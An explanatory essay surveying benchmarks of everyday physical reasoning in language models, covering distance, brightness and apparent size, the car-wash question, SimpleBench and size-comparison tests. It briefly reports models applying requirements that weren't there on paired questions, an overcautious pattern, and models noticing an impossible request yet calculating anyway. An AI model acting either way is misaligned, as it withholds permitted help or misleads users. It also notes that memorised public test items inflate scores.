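This problem comes from the dataset's design. *A Generate-Validate Approach to Answering Questions about Qualitative Relationships* (2019) lists QuaRel's 19 properties, with 25 relations between pairs of them. The properties include brightness, apparent size and distance but not luminosity or actual size, so the workers had no reason to mention those two. *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* (2025) makes the related criticism that the questions draw on a fixed set of relations and differ only in their stories and subject matter.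 Even the good question about the Moon and the stars doesn't require weighing size against distance, because the only alternative it offers is that the stars are closer, and the single rule is enough to reject that.

QuaRTz includes flipped questions to catch programs that match words, but some of the flips went wrong. One of its 400 background sentences explains that the energy of an electromagnetic wave is more diluted farther from the source because it spreads over a larger area, which is the reasoning behind the inverse-square law. In a flipped question based on this sentence, on Hugging Face, Ned notices that the wave has stayed at its origin, but the reader has to say whether it is more or less diluted "as it travels", which contradicts the premise.

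At least two more of the 18 flipped questions on the same page contradict themselves. In one, Mona makes her lemonade less acidic by adding lemons. In the other, Ian compares two objects that both have few colliding particles, but the answer options refer to the one with many. The expected answer to Ian's question also reverses the rule it is based on.

These flaws weaken the evidence from the flipped questions but don't overturn it. Three bad questions in 18 is about 17%, so if that rate held throughout and a program got every bad question wrong, it would lose about 17 points. But the version of BERT trained on science questions scored 43 points lower on the flipped questions than on the originals.

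### A lamp question in four versions

A better test would change one quantity at a time and make the answer depend on both distance and output. For example, on a clear night, two bare lamps stand beside a dark road, each shining equally in all directions. Nora holds up a white card facing both of them, 10 metres from the near lamp and 30 metres from the far one. Somebody switches on one lamp at a time. Which lamp lights the card more strongly, or do they light it equally, or is it impossible to tell?

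The card avoids the ambiguity of the illuminated shop sign because the light falling on the card follows the inverse-square law no matter how large the bulbs look.

The far lamp is three times as far away, so it needs nine times the output to match the near one. The four versions give it the same output as the near lamp, then 5 times, 20 times and 9 times as much. It then lights the card 1/9, 5/9, 20/9 and exactly 1 times as strongly as the near lamp does. Each way of answering produces its own pattern:

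| How the answer is chosen | Same output | 5 times | 20 times | 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square law (correct) | Near | Near | Far | Equal |
| The nearer lamp always wins | Near | Near | Near | Near |
| The stronger lamp always wins | Equal | Far | Far | Far |
| Output divided by plain distance | Near | Far | Far | Far |
| Directions only, no amounts | Near | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |

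Much of this is lost in the total score. A program that always picks the nearer lamp, ignoring output, gets two of the four versions right. So does one that divides output by distance instead of distance squared, but it fails on different versions. A purely qualitative theory like Forbus's would produce the last row.

The versions also limit how wrong a program's rule can be while still giving correct answers. Suppose the program assumes that light falls off as distance to some power p. It then answers the second version correctly only if 3ᵖ is more than 5, so p must be above 1.46, and the third only if 3ᵖ is less than 20, so p must be below 2.73. The tie requires p to be exactly 2. A program that guesses among the four options has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four versions right, and a few more sets with other numbers would make a perfect score by luck very unlikely.

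A fifth version, essentially the question about Mike's flashlight, leaves out the outputs, so the correct answer is "impossible to tell". That option has to appear in every version, because including it only in this one would give the answer away.

### How people score

The human score for QuaRel, 96.4%, comes from one person, who got ten questions wrong. The human score for QuaRTz, 95.0%, is the average for three people who answered the same 100 questions. One person's score can't show how much people differ, and an average of three isn't much better.

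QuaRel's human score also shows less about physics than it seems to. The person scored 95.0% on the friction questions, which make up about half the set, so about seven of the ten misses were on friction and about three on everything else. If flawed questions about brightness and apparent size are as common in the development set as in the sample above, the set contains about ten of them, and the person must have given the expected answer to most of them.

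Ordinary readers who hear that a flashlight is closer than a lamp assume that other things are equal, and the workers who wrote the questions assumed the same. Tafjord and colleagues took the high score as a sign of the dataset's quality. The score is good evidence that readers understand what the writers meant, but not that the expected answers follow from the stories.

The three people who answered the QuaRTz questions saw the relevant background sentence with each one, so their score is a fair comparison for the version of BERT that also received the right sentence. Tafjord and colleagues didn't test people without the sentence, so there is no human score to compare with the version of BERT that worked without it. They also give no separate human score for the flipped questions, where a comparison would be most useful.

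The questions contain some evidence of what people get wrong. Besides the stars that came closer, the QuaRel questions on Hugging Face include one in which a feather falls more slowly than a rock because "its gravity" is weaker, when the real reason is air resistance. Paid workers wrote these questions to fit a rule they were given, so they may not have believed every story they made up. But the workers who supplied the answers didn't catch the mistakes. Language models are trained on what people write, which includes many such mistakes, and a model that repeats them scores better on a test that contains them.

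### What people see

People also judge size and distance by looking, and the written questions don't measure an ability they have when they do so, called size constancy. This is the tendency to see an object as keeping its size while its distance changes. As the friend approaches, the friend's image on Marley's retina grows, so "larger" is the right answer about the angle, but Marley would normally see a person of constant size getting nearer.

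Size constancy depends on information about distance, much of which is lost in the dark. In *Real objects maintain superior size-distance scaling to afterimages*, Millard, Sperandio and Chouinard tested 20 people in a dark room. A screen on a track showed a ring at one of ten distances between about 2 and 6 metres. The researchers scaled the ring to span 4.28 degrees of visual angle at every distance, making it about 15 centimetres wide at the nearest position and 44 at the farthest. After each trial, participants estimated the distance and adjusted a second ring to match the size they had seen. Someone who judged by the angle alone would choose the same size every time, while someone with perfect constancy would choose a ring three times as wide for the farthest position as for the nearest.

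In half the trials, the screen was blank and participants saw an afterimage, the faint ring that remains visible after someone stares at a bright one. An afterimage is fixed on the retina, so the angle it spans can't change. Under Emmert's law, it looks larger when it appears on a more distant surface. Real rings followed this law closely even in the dark, but afterimages deviated from it substantially. Both followed it slightly more closely when people had time to get used to the darkness.

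Millard and colleagues found that participants made larger distance errors for rings that looked brighter to them, especially real rings, even though the light from the real rings gave no information about their distance. The real rings always had the same angular size and the same light per unit of visible area, so the light reaching the eye was the same at every distance.

Millard and colleagues review earlier experiments which found that perspective lines, or turning the eyes towards a near object, can restore size constancy in the dark, but that merely knowing the object's distance seems not to. So a person can know the distance and still see the wrong size. Stating a rule and judging a scene are separate abilities in people, and doing well at one doesn't guarantee doing well at the other.

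### A fair standard

A language model's written answers should be compared with those of people who read the same words and have the same options. Comparing them with what people achieve by looking would be unfair, since the model has nothing to look at. The comparison also needs many more than four people, and separate scores for brightness and apparent size.

The test format has to allow for a good answer. Asked about Mike's flashlight, a careful reader might reply that it depends on the lamp. QuaRel doesn't offer that option, so the reader has to guess which answer the writer wanted. But a model that answered every everyday question with "it depends" would be tiresome and not very useful. One solution is to ask, for each story, which answer is more likely and whether the story gives enough information to be sure. People answer the first question easily, but neither human score measures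 how reliably they answer the second.

The standard should also depend on the version of the question. Anyone who has watched someone carry a lantern away should be able to answer the version with two equal lamps. In another version, the farther lamp has nine times the output, so the two look equally bright. Few people could work that out without the inverse-square law. A model that misses it may still have as good an everyday grasp of lamps as most adults, so the fair comparison is with people who have learned the formula.

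## How well do large language models answer everyday questions about distance?

The best of the 2018 parsers answered 68.7% of QuaRel's test questions correctly, and most of the parsers' errors came from confusing the two situations in a story. In *Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming*, Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the same questions to Davinci and Curie, two versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Davinci has about 175 billion adjustable values, and Curie has about 6.7 billion.

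They fine-tuned each model on QuaRel's training questions in two ways. In the first, the model read the story and answered A or B. In the second, called STAR, GPT-3 replaced the 2018 neural parser. It only translated the story into a logical form, and a separate logic program worked out the answer from hand-written relations.

| Model and method | All test questions | Friction questions |
|---|---|---|
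| Curie, direct answer | 63.5% | 52.7% |
| Curie with the logic program | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| Davinci, direct answer | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| Davinci with the logic program | 90.5% | 93.5% |

The logic program helped the small model, Curie, a great deal, but on the full test it made no difference to the large one, Davinci. Curie's direct answers on friction were barely better than guessing. Friction questions make up about half the set, so Curie must have got roughly three quarters of the rest right, including the questions on distance taken together with the other topics. Davinci's direct answers came fairly close to the human score. On the development questions, it got about 19 of 278 wrong, and the one person who answered them got ten wrong.

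Rajasekharan and colleagues concluded that Davinci has some ability to reason and that Curie lacks the ability this task needs. That may be right, but Davinci had also been trained on nearly two thousand questions built on the same short list of relations, so it could have learned the list from them. Curie's 85.2% isn't directly comparable with the 68.7% from 2018, because the translation prompt named the two situations (such as "wood floor" and "thick carpet"), while the earlier parser had to find them. With the logic program, some of the remaining errors came from vocabulary. For a story that mentioned smoke, GPT-3 wrote "smoke" as the property, but the program only included "heat".

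### A correct explanation and a wrong answer

Fine-tuning makes it hard to tell what a model knew beforehand. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Qualitative Reasoning Tasks*, AlGhamdi, Nuamah and Bundy (2024) gave 2,694 QuaRTz questions to two later OpenAI models without fine-tuning or worked examples, and asked them to explain each answer. GPT-3.5 scored 73.8% and GPT-4 scored 83.3%.

In one question, a team is designing a submarine to study fish far below the surface and has to check that it can withstand the pressure. The easier test will be to send it down to (A) 500 feet or (B) 1500 feet. The correct answer is A, because pressure increases with depth and the hull is under less strain at 500 feet. The model answered B, even though its explanation included almost all of this reasoning, such as that deeper water means higher pressure and that 1500 feet would be the "more rigorous test".

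The explanation supports answer A, so the model's knowledge of pressure was not the problem. B would have been correct if the question had asked for the harder test, and this is one of QuaRTz's flipped questions. The greater depth is also the more familiar choice in a story about a deep-diving submarine. In another example, the model was asked whether a rock half a mile down is warmer or cooler than a rock a mile down. It correctly explained that the rock a mile down is hotter, but then answered "higher", which describes the deeper rock instead of the one in the question. The 2018 parsers made the same kind of mistake.

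The standard prompt asked the models to choose an answer letter first and then justify it, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice. AlGhamdi and colleagues also tried the reverse order but did not report its accuracy.

The researchers also tried adding hints. For the submarine, the hints stated that pressure increases with depth, labeled 500 feet as the smaller depth, and matched "easier" with less pressure. Someone with those hints would hardly need to know any physics. Yet GPT-3.5 gained only 11 correct answers and GPT-4 only seven, which raised GPT-4's score to 83.6%. Reading the explanations by hand, the researchers found 65 from GPT-4 with hints that went from a correct principle to a wrong conclusion, compared with 26 without hints. In a question about taking resistors out of a circuit, the model correctly inferred that the total resistance would fall, but then wrote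 that the hints pointed to a rise. The hints gave the general rule that more resistors mean more resistance, and the model treated them as a description of the question.

Some of the published figures conflict. GPT-3.5's score with hints appears as both 75.5% and 74.5%, but the 2,004 correct answers listed beside it give 74.4%. For GPT-4, a table lists 1,525 answers and 169 missing ones, exactly 1,000 short of the 2,694 total. The 1,525 is probably a misprint for 2,525, because GPT-4 could not have given 2,245 correct answers out of 1,525. If so, GPT-4 was right on about 89% of the questions it answered, and part of its shortfall came from questions it didn't answer.

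### Reading the rule

Four decades after *Qualitative Process Theory*, Kenneth Forbus was still trying to get programs to read such relations in ordinary English. In *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* (2025), he and Xin Lian combined a rule-based language system with Phi-4, a fairly small language model from Microsoft. Phi-4 simplified sentences and helped fill gaps in the system's dictionary, and the rule-based part handled the rest.

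They tested whether the programs could extract the relation from QuaRTz's background sentences, not answer its questions. For a sentence about slower particles and lower temperature, the correct output is (speed −) (temperature −). Half the credit is for finding the quantities and half for getting their directions right. On 81 sentences, the rule-based system scored 11.8 out of 100, the combination 30.9 and Phi-4 alone 87.9.

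The programs had more trouble finding the right quantity than giving the direction. When any of them found the right quantity, it gave the right sign at least 90% of the time on average. The rule-based system mostly failed before that point, because it couldn't parse the sentence or didn't recognise the quantity. Rewriting the sentences sometimes made the results worse. Phi-4 turned "More people need more resources", which the system could already read, into a sentence about people who "need more resources than people".

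Phi-4's high score doesn't measure whether it can apply a rule such as "farther means dimmer" to a story after extracting it from a sentence. The score may also partly reflect memorization. Lian and Forbus warn that QuaRTz has been on the open web since its publication and that language models have very likely trained on all of it. Memorization may also have raised GPT-4's score of 83.3%, although GPT-4 clearly didn't remember all the answers.

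### When the distance is a distraction

Nobody has published a test of current language models on everyday stories about brightness and distance. QuaRel contains such questions, but GPT-3's scores cover all its topics together, and GPT-3 is long out of date. The closest evidence about the models of 2026 comes from questions that state a distance but whose answers depend on something else. These are relevant to lamps because a model that answers them from the distance alone makes much the same mistake as one that picks the nearer lamp as brighter without accounting for how much light each lamp gives out.

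The best-known everyday question about distance spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, using Opper, a company that provides access to models from many developers. In a single run, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk".

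Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. Another 15 were right sometimes, including GPT-5 with seven out of ten, and 33 were never right. Of the 530 answers, 106 (20%) were correct. The survey company Rapidata put the same question and the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven models did better. The human score was lower than Wunderlich expected, perhaps because offering walking as an option implies that walking would work.

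Nearly all the wrong answers argued that walking 50 metres is quick, saves fuel and is better for the environment. That is true, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Some models came closer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking there and then driving the car through, though the car would still be at home. Correct answers could be just as badly reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" in the first run, arguing that walkers burn calories and producing food causes pollution. It gave the same argument in the next ten runs but concluded "walk" every time.

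Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* reports a later poll in which 22 of 35 models still recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. The poll is undated but includes GPT-5.4 Mini. Its results are harder to interpret than earlier ones because newer models may have been trained on web pages that contain the question and its answer.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) widened the test to 100 short questions, five in each of 20 categories. In one category, which resembles the car wash question, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore and the owner asks whether to walk or sail. Another category, "wrong vantage point", is about things that can't be seen from the place the question suggests. It is the closest of the 20 to asking how a lamp looks to someone.

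Those two categories were the hardest, with an average of 40% across eight models in March 2026. GPT-4o, from 2024, answered every question in both wrong. Across all categories, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3% with extended thinking, a setting in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers. GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% with a similar setting, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Tang didn't test any Gemini model. Tang also had no human scores, so the claim that people find the questions trivially easy is based only on their design, and the car-wash result is a reason to doubt it.

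### Why "near" wins

The usual explanation is the pull of a familiar pattern. In ordinary text, a short distance is a good reason to walk, so a model learns to follow "50 metres away" with "walk" and doesn't reliably adjust when the purpose of the trip rules it out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured this pull in seven models whose files anyone can download. With such models, researchers can read off the probability of each answer instead of waiting to see which one comes out. They calculated

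s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is above zero when the model favours walking. They did this at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for trips to a car wash and for trips to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

For a model that takes account of the need to bring the car, s should stay below zero for the car wash at every distance. None of the seven had such a flat curve. Their preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as for the coffee shop, except that it was lower throughout:

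s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

where δ is a roughly constant negative number, from −2.0 to −10.1 depending on the model. The purpose of the trip therefore had some influence, but only as a weight on the scales, and at short range the distance outweighed it. Six of the models preferred walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

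The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance. But it was only slightly inclined to walk even for a coffee 10 metres away, where s was 0.9. A shift of −2.5 lowers s to −1.6, which gives "walk" about a one-in-six chance. So its answer was right, though distance affected it in the same way as it affected the others. Its preference was also fragile, as it chose "drive" only once in Wunderlich's ten runs.

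A model can therefore answer correctly just because it tends to choose the cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which changing a word or two reverses the right choice. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The four-version lamp question works the same way. The table gives the share of cautious answers and a paired score, which is the average accuracy across both versions.

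| Who answered (2026) | Cautious when necessary | Cautious when unnecessary | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 80.5% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first among the ten models tested on the first column alone, but fourth on the paired scores. The human scores are slightly inflated because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which most raters agreed. Even so, the best models were close to people on these pairs. Their main fault was applying requirements that weren't there, whereas the car wash question became famous because models missed a real one. Questions in which an object has to be present at the destination were the exception. In a separate set of questions from the same study, 14 models averaged 61.5%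 on this type and between 82% and 93% on the others.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) includes 500 everyday questions that state the deciding fact. On 211 of them (42.2%), at least one of the tested models still followed the more obvious cue. This suggests that models don't fail only because the deciding fact is unstated. A single model's failure rate could be much lower than 42.2%, because a question counts as a failure if any model got it wrong.

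Another proposal is that models have the necessary knowledge but the way the task is presented keeps them from using it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 1,145 requests that can't be carried out as described, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, and added numbers that make them look like calculation problems. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to calculate in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 27.7%. In another 21.7% of cases, GPT-5.5 noticed the problem but did the calculation anyway. The models did worse on requests with more irrelevant numbers.

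Wu and colleagues revised and selected the requests to make a strong model fail, so these percentages do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They also returned to cases in which a model had noticed the problem but complied, and found that the models could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it on its own. This fits the proposal, but it is weaker support than it seems, because the models had already shown in those cases that they knew something was wrong. The result is less informative about cases in which a model noticed nothing.

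### What step-by-step reasoning changes

If a model fails because it answers "walk" before taking the car into account, making it write down the purpose of the trip first should help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 attempts at each version of the prompt and a car wash 100 metres away. The model was never right when given only the question. It was right 30% of the time when Jo added facts about the user, such as the model of car and where it was parked, and 85% of the time when the instructions made it set out the situation and the task before the action and the result. The extra facts were more directly relevant than the instructions, so the larger improvement seems to have come from writing down the goal before making the decision.

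The instructions were much less effective inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instructions alone led the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right answer in all 100 trials. When they were placed inside a working product's long system prompt, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another.

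Both experiments use a question whose answer is always "drive", so their results can't show whether a model is reasoning better or just has a stronger tendency to answer "drive". Li and colleagues found that one of their prompts raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions where the hidden requirement applied, but on the matched pairs it didn't improve the model's ability to tell when the requirement applied. Of the 12 comparisons between prompts that they planned in advance, only one showed a benefit.

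On BrainBench, extended thinking added about three points for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Tang also reports gains and losses by category, and argues that models sometimes abandon a good first answer as they keep thinking. There are too few answers to support much of this. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the totals are out of 300 for 100 questions, which means three runs. Each category therefore has only 15 answers per model. With thinking, GPT-5.4 got two more answers right on the car-wash type of question, and Claude Opus 4.6 got one fewer. The largest loss was four answers, on questions that invite a common physics mistake.

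### The latest scores

The longest record of progress on questions like these comes from SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions with six options each. About 40% involve space, and the rest involve time, social situations and misleading wording. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, models get a standard prompt to think step by step and pick the most realistic answer, and each score is an average over five runs. Random guessing would score about 16.7%.

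The early scores come from the November 2025 leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. Mikhail Doroshenko reported the June 2026 score in a newsletter. The leaderboard as of 8 September 2026 comes from *SimpleBench* (2026) by Tabbit, which makes a web browser.

| Model | Score | Date of the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | November 2025 |
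| o1-preview | 41.7% | November 2025 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 61.6% | November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | November 2025 |
| Claude Fable | 81.9% | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | September 2026 |
| Human average | 83.7% | – |

GPT-4o was hardly better than guessing, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, well below chance. A score that low means the model systematically chose wrong options, as BERT did on the flipped questions. By September 2026, the best models had passed the human average, so the benchmark's title was out of date.

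The size of the models' lead over the human average is uncertain. That average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, and the small sample of 225 answers alone gives a margin of error of about five points either way. The best human score was 95.4%. The nine people had about three minutes per question and were warned that there might be traps, so they were more on their guard than the 10,000 people who answered the car wash question.

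SimpleBench's leaderboard score combines every type of question, so a model could gain ten points on social situations and none on space. Memorization is less of a concern than with QuaRTz, because only ten of SimpleBench's questions are public. The car wash question, by contrast, is probably in the training data of any model trained on web text since February 2026.

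## Do language models know how large things are?

Everyday questions about apparent size seldom state how large the objects are, because readers already know. Suppose a mouse 5 centimetres tall is one metre from an observer, and an elephant 3 metres tall is 40 metres away. Dividing height by distance gives 0.05 radians for the mouse and 0.075 for the elephant, so the elephant looks taller. If the elephant is 100 metres away instead, its apparent height drops to 0.03 radians and the mouse looks taller. The elephant is larger and farther away in both cases, so someone who knows only those two facts can't tell which animal will look taller.

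The answer depends on how much taller the elephant is than the mouse. It is 60 times as tall, so the two look equally tall when the elephant is 60 times as far away. Rough estimates of the heights are often enough. If both are within 10% of the truth, the estimated ratio is between 49 and 73, which still gives the right answer at 40 metres and at 100.

Most published tests cover only the order of sizes. They use pairwise comparisons, such as whether an ant is larger than a bird, and ordering questions, such as which of several objects is tallest. A model could pass both kinds of test even if it estimated that an elephant is only twice as tall as a mouse. To test whether a model can estimate actual sizes, researchers have to ask for answers in units, such as the height of a microwave in centimetres.

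### Sizes that nobody writes down

The sizes of things are hard to learn from text because people rarely state the obvious, such as that their house is bigger than they are. Forbes and Choi (2017), in *Verb Physics*, call this reporting bias, and they tried to get around it by inferring relative sizes from sentences that don't mention size. For example, "Tyler entered his house" makes sense only if the house is larger than Tyler, and if one thing throws another, the thrower is usually larger and heavier.

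Their program estimated two sets of unknowns together: the relative sizes of pairs of objects, such as whether a person is larger than a basketball, and the size relations implied by verbs, such as whether throwers are larger than what they throw. If a large collection of text contained enough phrases about people throwing basketballs, the program linked those two unknowns and pushed them towards the same answer. Evidence about basketballs then became evidence about throwing, and so about other things that people throw. The program also linked similar objects, which it identified from word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near a given word in text, so words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists.

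Paid workers labelled 3,656 pairs of objects by whether the first object was larger than the second, smaller or about the same size. Given 5% of these labels, the program predicted the labels for new pairs. Always giving the most common label was right 51% of the time. A simple classifier that used only the word vectors was right 71% of the time, and the full program 75%.

So the verbs added just four points. With fewer labelled verbs, the program scored 68%, below the 71% for word vectors alone. Verbs can also mislead, since firefighters can contain a forest fire without being larger than it. But the 71% shows that a few labelled examples were enough to recover a good deal about size from patterns of word use. *Can Large Language Models put 2 and 2 together?* (2024) draws a similar conclusion from this early work. In *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context*, Kondo, Sugawara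 and Aizawa (2023) found that the larger models they tested could infer unusual sizes from words like "in" and "into" but not from verbs.

### A forecast about scale

*PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models know how objects rank by size without any labelled examples. Its 18,736 questions come from 14 templates about everyday physics, filled in with different objects. The height questions use a book, a microwave, a table, a car, a house and a mountain. In one template, somebody drops four balls from the heights of four of these objects, and the model has to pick the ball that takes longest, or shortest, to fall. In another, four staircases lead to the tops of the objects, and the model has to pick the hardest or easiest to climb. The circumference questions are about how long it takes to walk around each object, or how much paint a circle around it needs.

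The 17 general-purpose models averaged 28.6% on height and 25.2% on circumference, where guessing would get 25%. ALBERT-XL, a relative of BERT, had the best average over all ten topics, 31.8%, with 42.0% on height. The questions require some physics as well as knowing the order of sizes, so a wrong answer doesn't show which the model lacked. But errors also depended on where the story mentioned the correct object, which has little to do with physics or size. Across all the topics that list four objects, T5, a family of models from Google, was right 52.4% of the time if the story mentioned the correct object first and 1.9% of the time if it came third.

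Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. The largest T5 had 48 times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only about six points higher. They predicted that scaling up wouldn't solve the problem, and that even much more text would probably help only marginally, because people don't learn physical reasoning from text. They based this prediction on fairly small models, the largest of which had about 3 billion parameters, roughly a sixtieth as many as the Davinci version of GPT-3.

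Their own results give a reason for doubt. UnifiedQA is a version of T5 further trained on written questions and answers. With 3 billion parameters, it scored 55.2% on height and 66.9% on circumference, against 35.6% and 29.8% for plain T5 of the same size. Part of the gain may have come from the format, since UnifiedQA received the four options as a list while T5 had to fill a gap in a sentence. Still, the improvement was far more than marginal, and it came from text, without any pictures.

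UnifiedQA had not learned to read the question reliably. Its accuracy on height differed by 46 points between questions with opposite superlatives, such as "longest" and "shortest". With an average of 55.2%, that would mean about 78% on one wording and 32% on the other, almost the same split as BERT showed on QuaRTz's original and flipped questions. A model that knew the order of heights perfectly but always picked the largest object would get 100% on one wording and 0% on the other, so UnifiedQA may have known more about size than its average suggests.

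### Is a coin smaller than a table?

*Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests comparisons of physical properties directly. Its benchmark, VEC, covers "visual" properties such as colour, size and height, and "embodied" ones that people learn by handling things, such as mass, temperature and hardness. It includes 500 comparisons of size, 500 of height and 654 of mass.

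For OPT, a family of text-only models from Meta, the researchers didn't ask a question at all. They took two sentences, "A coin is smaller than a table" and "A coin is larger than a table", and counted the one the model found less surprising as its answer. They measured surprise by perplexity,

PPL(s) = P(s)^(−1/n)

where P(s) is the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence and n is the number of word fragments in it.

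The largest OPT model has 1,400 times as many adjustable values as the smallest. Over that range, accuracy on size rose from 46.0% to 59.2%, though the latter figure has a reported spread of nine points either way. Accuracy on height stayed around 56%, and accuracy on mass stayed at 50%, the same as guessing. OPT did much better on materials, such as whether a guitar is made of wood or glass, and the largest model scored 85.5%. On height and mass, at least, the forecast that scaling would not help was correct for models well beyond those it was based on.

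Text encoders, the parts that turn sentences into numbers, did better when they came from models trained on pictures with captions, even though they received only text in these tests. DeCLIP's encoder, with only 63 million parameters, scored 76.9% on size, and BLIP's scored 83.9% on mass. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Li, Xu and colleagues tested CLIP-type models differently. They checked whether "a photo of a coin" or "a photo of a table" was closer to "a photo of a small object", and reported results for whichever adjective worked best. They also trained small models from scratch on the same captions. The model that also had the pictures scored 62.6% on size, while the OPT-style model, which had only the captions, scored 50.5%, so better text does not fully explain the difference.

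OPT could have known the relative sizes and still scored low on this test. Reporting bias affects the test as well as the training, because hardly anyone writes that a coin is smaller than a table. Both that sentence and its reverse are improbable, so the result may depend on things like how common the phrase "larger than" is.

### The same questions for people and models

Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, used direct questions and, unusually, gave them to a reasonable number of people. Their test has 20 yes-or-no questions for each of 16 relations. One relation, order of size, includes whether a country is longer than a town. Another, order of intensity, includes whether coal is shinier than aluminium foil. This is closer to brightness than anything in PROST or VEC, but it doesn't involve distance. They chose comparisons that would surprise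 readers, often between things of vastly different scales, and dropped any they found on the web in nearly the same words.

The 61 people who completed the test were native English speakers with at least a master's degree. The models' ranges in the table cover two wordings of the questions, one of which names the relation ("In terms of order of size, ...").

| Who answered | Order of size (out of 20) | Order of intensity (out of 20) |
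|---|---|---|
| People, average | 18.8 | 18.7 |
| People, middle 95% | 17–20 | 16–20 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| ChatGPT | 13–16 | 17–19 |

Guessing would get ten right on average, and text-davinci-002 did hardly better on either relation, though it was within the human range on synonyms and on cause and effect. ChatGPT reached the human range on intensity but was just below it on size. Small differences mean little with only 20 questions, because guessing would get 13 or more right about one time in eight, though it would reach 16 much less often.

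Collier and colleagues also swapped the two things in each question to test whether the models were responding only to the words. The models often failed on questions about cause and effect, accepting both that a missing wheel stops a car from running and that a car stops a missing wheel from running. The swap revealed no such problem on questions about size and intensity. The weak scores on size therefore look like the result of missing or inaccessible knowledge rather than confusion about which object was which, the main fault of the 2018 parsers.

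### From protons to the universe

Twenty questions are too few to show how much the wording matters. In *POSQA*, Shu, Han and colleagues (2023) asked 12,000 questions comparing the sizes of 92 things, from a proton to the universe. These sizes span about 42 powers of ten, so a very rough idea of scale should be enough for most pairs. Half the questions ask "Is A bigger than B?" and half ask which of the two is bigger. The questions use "smaller" as often as "bigger".

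GPT-3 got 52% of the yes-or-no questions right and 69% of the "which" questions. The yes-or-no score is a poor measure of its knowledge, because a program that always answers "yes" would get exactly half right. Shu and colleagues also report macro-F1, which averages separate scores for the "yes" and "no" answers. That program would score 0.33 and GPT-3 scored 0.38, so GPT-3 must have given the same answer to more than nine questions in ten. Shu and colleagues noticed that it often began with the wrong word and then gave a correct explanation, much as GPT-4 did with the submarine.

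GPT-3.5 didn't have this tendency and scored 69% and 73%. The researchers then put a statement of each object's size before the question, in several versions.

| What GPT-3.5 received | "Is A bigger?" | "Which is bigger?" |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 69% | 73% |
| Both correct sizes | 90% | 90% |
| The same statements with the sizes blanked out | 80% | 64% |
| The two sizes swapped | 38% | 29% |

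Even when given both sizes, GPT-3.5 got one question in ten wrong. More surprisingly, statements without figures (third row) raised the yes-or-no score by 11 points, about half as much as the real sizes did, and lowered the other score by nine. Changes in wording that carry no information about size could therefore move a score by about ten points, as much as many of the differences between models in these tests. When the sizes were swapped, GPT-3.5 mostly answered according to the false figures, although it isn't obvious that it should have ignored them.

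One way to keep a preference for "yes" from affecting the score is to avoid asking for an answer. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2025), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, used minimal pairs, which are passages that differ only in the detail that matters. As the 2024 preprint puts it, a model has to match a target text with a plausible or implausible context. For size, one context might be "The red box fits inside the blue box" (C₁) and the other "The blue box fits inside the red box" (C₂). The targets would be "The red box is smaller than the blue box" (T₁) and "The red box is larger than the blue box" (T₂). The model passes if

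P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

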